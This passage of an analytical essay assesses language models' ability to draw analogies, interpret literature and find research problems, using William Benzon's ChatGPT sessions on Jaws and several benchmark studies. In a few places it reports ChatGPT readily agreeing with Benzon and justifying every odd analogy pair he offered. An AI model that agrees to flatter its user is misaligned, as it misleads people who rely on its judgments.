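Analogy researchers distinguish stories that are alike on the surface, with similar characters or settings, from stories that share only an underlying pattern. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2024 test in which six language models had to pick the story analogous to a given one. None matched human performance. GPT-4 came close when the right story was also similar on the surface, but on average the six models did worst when the right story looked different and the wrong one looked similar. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) adds that scores on analogies between stories that looked different were often below chance, as one would expect if surface similarity misled the models.

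Several of ChatGPT's mistakes about Girard seem to come from relying on surface resemblance. A hungry shark resembles a person with a desire, and a man who dies while others survive resembles a sacrifice, but the relations between the parts differ. This explanation is a conjecture, since nobody tested ChatGPT on *Jaws* in a way that would separate the two kinds of likeness.

Newer systems are much better at distant analogies. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. They gave each system one story and had it score how closely each of 20 others paralleled it. Stories written for the same proverb counted as matches. Some non-matching stories resembled the first on the surface, so a system couldn't succeed by comparing settings and characters. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a matching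 story above a non-matching one in about 89 percent of pairs. Two small Llama models did so in 49 and 45 percent, no better than guessing.

This task is harder in one respect than what Benzon asked of ChatGPT, because nobody told the systems which proverb to look for. But the stories are only a few sentences long, and "slow and steady wins the race" has far fewer parts than a mimetic crisis. The systems also only had to recognise a parallel, without explaining it.

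*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) suggests that explaining is harder. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open questions, each with an ideal answer, and six of these experts scored the answers of 17 language models from 0 to 2. On the 40 questions involving literary analysis, the models averaged 35.1 percent of the maximum score. That average includes weak models, including two that had not been trained to answer questions and scored under 3 percent across the benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 72.3 percent across all subjects.

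GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked the 17 almost exactly as the experts did, also scored a second set of answers on separate criteria. It gave the literary analysis answers 83.7 percent for relevance, 36.9 percent for accuracy and 27.6 percent for how much of the ideal answer they covered. ChatGPT's answers about Girard were similar in that they stayed on topic but were often wrong.

The coverage score measures agreement with one scholar's idea of a complete answer, so it needs some caution. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) argues that judges should check a language model's unexpected interpretations against the text and the task. Likewise, Benzon's choice of Quint doesn't by itself make ChatGPT's choice of the shark wrong. Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this difficulty. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and Laban, 2025) tested the leading language models of the time on 1,331 such questions,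 adapted from university classes in close reading. The models got between 49.7 and 69.7 percent right, and experienced readers beat them on 10 of 11 tasks.

Some of the questions that Foster and colleagues found hardest for language models contain a false assumption. One is how Othello's line "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee" demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. It doesn't, because he has no suspicions yet. The models averaged 25.4 percent on the 20 questions in the category that includes such questions. Benzon's question, "How does mimetic desire work in *Jaws*?", likewise assumes that it does. His January prompt was more open, asking whether ChatGPT could use Girard's ideas to analyse the film, but none of the four answers mentioned anything in *Jaws* that the ideas don't fit.

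## Applying a theory and thinking of one

Benzon supplied every theory that ChatGPT applied to *Jaws*, both in the staged session and in *Second Time Around*. In his *3 Quarks Daily* article, he compared the exercise to assignments in high school and the early years of college, though he declined to rate ChatGPT's work at that level. In such assignments, the teacher usually chooses both the book and the idea to apply to it.

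Benzon had no assignment when he watched *Jaws*. He had to find a question worth asking, which he considers harder than answering it, and ChatGPT only did the answering. The quality of its answers is therefore little evidence of whether it could have found the question. Benzon goes further in *Intellectual creativity, humans-in-the-loop, and AI* (2025), a series of blog posts. He argues that current AI systems can manage a bounded task, in which someone else has supplied the object to study and the ideas to apply to it, but not an open-ended search, in which one explores without a set problem until something worth working on appears.

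### How Benzon came to Girard

Benzon gives the fullest account of his own search in the second post of the series. In 2021 he streamed *Jaws* because it was an important film he had never seen, but he had no plans to write about it. Afterwards he read the Wikipedia article, as he does with most films, and learned that the three sequels were inferior. He was curious enough to try them, watched *Jaws 2* at least twice, and gave up on the other two.

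Benzon found *Jaws 2* clearly worse than *Jaws* and wanted to know why. He decided that the original was tighter, because its second part has only three men and a shark, whereas *Jaws 2* is crowded throughout. In *Intelligence, A.I. and analogy*, he adds that no character in the sequel compares with Quint. He then asked why Quint had to die, since killing the shark was enough to save the town, and what would have changed if Brody or Hooper had died instead. He considered a duller answer, that victory can't come too easily in this kind of story, so somebody has to die, and Quint is rather unpleasant. He also noticed that no celebration follows. Then it struck him that Quint, not the shark, was the sacrificial victim, which made him think of Girard.

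By this point he had watched *Jaws* three or four times and worked on it on and off for a week or two in January 2022. The rest went faster. He read about Girard online, because his own books were in storage, and consulted his friend David Porush, who had studied with Girard. He transcribed Quint's *Indianapolis* speech himself because none of the scripts he found matched the film. His first long post appeared on 9 February.

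Benzon stresses that Girard's ideas came to him "unbidden". He suspects that if he had been checking through a stock of theories, he might have passed over Girard, whose work he had never used to interpret anything.

But "unbidden" only describes how the idea felt when it arrived, and people often remember things without trying to. Benzon had known Girard's ideas since the 1960s. He had now spent days asking why a story about a threatened town required one man's death, and Girard's theory of sacrifice answers a similar question. Asking that question may have brought the theory to mind, much as Benzon's question about World War II got ChatGPT to mention the *Indianapolis* when his question about the Navy had not.

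Something similar seems to have happened two years later, when Benzon returned to the film in *Game Theory, Jaws, and Girard* (2024), this time with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. He writes that he doesn't know how he thought of it ("it just happened"), but then mentions that he had been looking at a passage in which Girard describes two of Shakespeare's characters as playing a game with each other. That passage is a likely source of the idea, though Benzon calls the source unimportant.

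If Benzon thought of Girard from memory, he would have to change his argument but not abandon it. Nobody had asked him about Quint, and he came to the question of Quint's death only by comparing films he had no need to compare. Noticing that the death needed explaining would then be harder than thinking of Girard afterward.

All of this depends on what Benzon recalled, two and three years later, of his own thinking. He says he can't remember what brought him back to the film after the first viewing, or how he judged the sequels. His two accounts differ slightly. In 2024 he writes that he decided on an article only after he had published some preliminary posts and shown Porush a draft, and in 2025 that he decided to write about the film when he thought of Girard. In *Serendipity in the Wild* (2026), a working paper, he explains that he uses his own cases because he knows what he did, when,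 and why. That is a good reason to trust him about the viewings and the drafts, but a weaker one to trust him about the moment when Girard came to mind, which he doesn't claim to understand.

### From a question to a claim

Benzon first raised the issue as a question at the end of the December 2022 article. He dismissed the idea that ChatGPT's performance meant superintelligence was coming. In *Intelligence, A.I. and analogy*, from May 2024, he accepts that a later system may surpass people but argues that confident predictions of this ignore how people solve problems. He compares his own work on *Jaws* to prospecting for gold and then building the equipment to mine and refine it. In his comparison, ChatGPT only had to put the ore in the hopper and, with his help, turn the crank.

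In the same post, Benzon responds to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. At a panel discussion in October 2023, Hinton recalled asking GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. GPT-4 replied that their energies are very different, but that both are chain reactions: the more heat a heap produces, the faster it produces heat. Hinton added that GPT-4 knows about 10,000 times as much as a person, so it will be able to see analogies that people can't.

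Benzon replies that Hinton supplied the heap and the bomb. To see new analogies, GPT-4 would have to search everything it knows and pick out the interesting pairs, and Hinton doesn't explain how it would do that. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related distinction on the same panel. He thought current systems could spot analogies, but he put invention on a further level. For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that would mean inventing the game of Go.

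Chess is Benzon's example of a search that computers can do. The rules determine which positions can follow from any other, so all possible games form a tree, and a program can look ahead along the branches and score the positions it reaches. Nobody has a comparable map of possible analogies or an agreed way of scoring them. Asking ChatGPT doesn't help, because it justified all ten of the odd pairs Benzon gave it. When he asked which was most like a kumquat, it suggested the MiG fighter jet, since both are compact. He imagines paying people to rate such explanations and training a language model on the ratings. But there are too many pairs to rate, and a rater with a taste for comedy would rate them differently from one interested in physics.

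This argument shows that nobody knows how to program a search for analogies, but not that a language model can't perform one. ChatGPT learned to discuss *Jaws* in training, without anyone programming a procedure for it. By the same reasoning, Benzon would lack the ability himself, since he answers "I don't know" when he asks what kind of process led him to Girard. He partly concedes the point, admitting that it is a bit churlish to expect a procedure from Hinton. But he replies that there must be some process, and that people who make predictions should think about the human one because it is the only example available. This is a fair complaint about Hinton's confidence, but it gives Benzon no reason to be confident of the opposite.

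A second example in the post began when Tyler Cowen observed on a podcast that seventeenth-century economists had no concept of supply and demand. Benzon had once quoted a passage mentioning double-entry bookkeeping in a post on how ideas develop, and he wondered whether such bookkeeping had helped lead to that concept. ChatGPT explained the analogy between the two very well when he asked, but he might never have thought of it without Cowen's remark. He concludes that discoveries like this depend on people with different histories who judge independently, and he doubts that copies of one language model are independent in this sense.

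By July 2025 Benzon had a reason for thinking that language models can't find their own problems. In the first post of *Intellectual creativity, humans-in-the-loop, and AI*, he writes that they operate only when someone gives them a prompt, and that the prompt serves as a boundary. But some prompts leave much more open than others. A request to find something worth writing about in *Jaws* would specify the film but not the question or the theory. Benzon's own search had outside prompts too, including the Wikipedia article's assessment of the sequels.

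Benzon leaves open whether the limit applies only to current designs or to AI in general. In 1990 he and Hays wrote that people would sooner or later build a technology able to do what only humans could do before. In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) answers that chatbots as we know them can't, but that what comes next perhaps could.

*Serendipity in the Wild*, published in January 2026, makes a firmer claim in its abstract, that language models don't take part in the exploration by which people discover what to investigate, and that finding problems "remains a distinctively human contribution". Benzon adds two cases to *Jaws*. One began with a surprising result from a web search for "Xanadu", and the other with a small oddity in the narrative of Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*. Both show a person searching without a set problem, but neither tests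 whether a machine could. Benzon also had ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, evaluate his case studies, and he ends the introduction with Claude's agreement that AI lacks open-ended curiosity. That agreement is poor support, given how readily ChatGPT had agreed with him about Quint's song.

The sessions on *Jaws* can't support the firmer claim, because Benzon never asked ChatGPT to choose a theory or to say why Quint had to die. He could have asked why Quint had to die in a conversation that didn't mention Girard, regenerated the answer a few dozen times, and counted how often ChatGPT brought up sacrifice. He could also have asked it for a good question about the film. An unpublished story would now work better than *Jaws*, since his essay has been online since 2022 and a newer language model may have learned the answer from it. No critic or researcher seems to have published a response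 to the *Jaws* exercise itself.

### Whether language models find good problems

Researchers have tested the broader claim on scientific ideas, which have one advantage over readings of films: other people can try them out.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. Before anyone carried out the ideas, the system's averaged 5.4 out of 10 and the human experts' averaged 4.6. Afterwards, the averages fell to 3.4 and 4.0. The difference between the final scores could be due to chance, but the difference between the two falls is too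 large for that.

The study supports Benzon's worry about scoring analogies, because even experts overrated the machine's ideas when they could only read them. It is less informative about open-ended search, because Si and colleagues fixed the seven topics in advance and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024.

A later experiment comes closer to letting language models decide what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a collection of papers published up to 2025 in one of four areas of computer science, and had them search it and propose new research. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Because human papers also differ from each other, the standard was the overlap among those papers. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was about 18 percent of that level for ideas and 26 percent for the literature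 they cited.

Zhong and colleagues counted the different tasks that proposals addressed in one area, automated research. The human papers covered 200 tasks. The same number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36 when the instructions named only the research area, which is the condition most like Benzon's search. Adding a list of the area's most common tasks and methods raised the total only to 39. Assigning each proposal a topic raised it to 125, and also letting the system consult earlier proposals raised it to 192. So the language model covered a wide range of tasks when topics were assigned, but otherwise kept returning to the same few. Benzon's doubt about whether copies of one language model are independent seems well founded here, although the count covers only one model in one area.

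Zhong and colleagues conclude that language models find a field's directions fairly well and fail mostly at turning them into concrete approaches. For two human papers, they show pairs of proposals that address the same problem, but only one proposal in each pair arrives at the human approach. The evidence that models can cover a field's directions comes largely from proposals with assigned topics. Still, the authors may well be right that models fail mostly at finding approaches. That would complicate Benzon's division of labour, because someone who had chosen a good problem would still need help finding an approach to it, which is the kind of step Benzon took when he went from Quint's death to Girard.

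Agreement with published papers is also an odd measure of originality, since a proposal as unusual as a Girardian reading of *Jaws* would probably match none of them. To allow for this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers score 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that matched no human paper averaged 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for human papers that matched no proposal. The unusual proposals were therefore mostly weaker, though reviewers were again judging ideas that nobody had tried. The six language models were also mostly small and inexpensive, so the results may underrate the best systems of 2026.

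Explicit search can find good questions in at least one field. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, generated questions about astronomy from papers published before a cutoff date and checked them against later papers. When Mao prompted a language model directly, 96 percent of its questions concerned things that astronomers went on to study, but the later papers answered only 15 percent of them, compared with 39 percent of the questions that Mao's system built from the structure of the published evidence. A version of the system with no language model also did better than direct prompting. This weakens Benzon's contrast with chess, since Mao could define a space of questions and have a program search it, although in a science with well-catalogued findings. The percentages are uncertain because two people who classified the outcomes agreed only slightly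 more often than chance would predict, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same when Mao changed the judge.

Language models have preferences about what to study next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a test in which eight of them chose among directions for follow-up research. The models often stuck with a direction the original authors hadn't recommended, though some choices changed when the options were reordered. A consistent preference isn't necessarily a good one, and here too the models chose from options someone else had drawn up.

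These systems can also fail at set problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gave seven AI agents 40 mathematical problems that people had recently solved, and no agent solved more than seven of them without web access. Benzon's contrast between bounded tasks and open-ended search therefore overlaps with a contrast between easy and hard tasks. Writing a passable Girardian essay on *Jaws* is a bounded task, but it is also fairly easy. Finding a new and fruitful question is hard for people too, which may partly explain why these systems do it poorly.

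Benzon's division describes current practice. According to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, people still choose the problems that AI agents work on, even as the agents make rapid progress on the research itself. The practice alone doesn't show whether people keep that job because the systems do it badly or because they want to decide what gets studied.

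The division may also be hard to maintain. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) raises the possibility that scientists who leave solving problems to AI will lose the expertise they need to find them. Benzon's account of *Jaws* gives some reason to take this seriously. He attributes his hunch about Quint to decades of interpreting texts, and much of that work must have been the kind of bounded task he gave ChatGPT.
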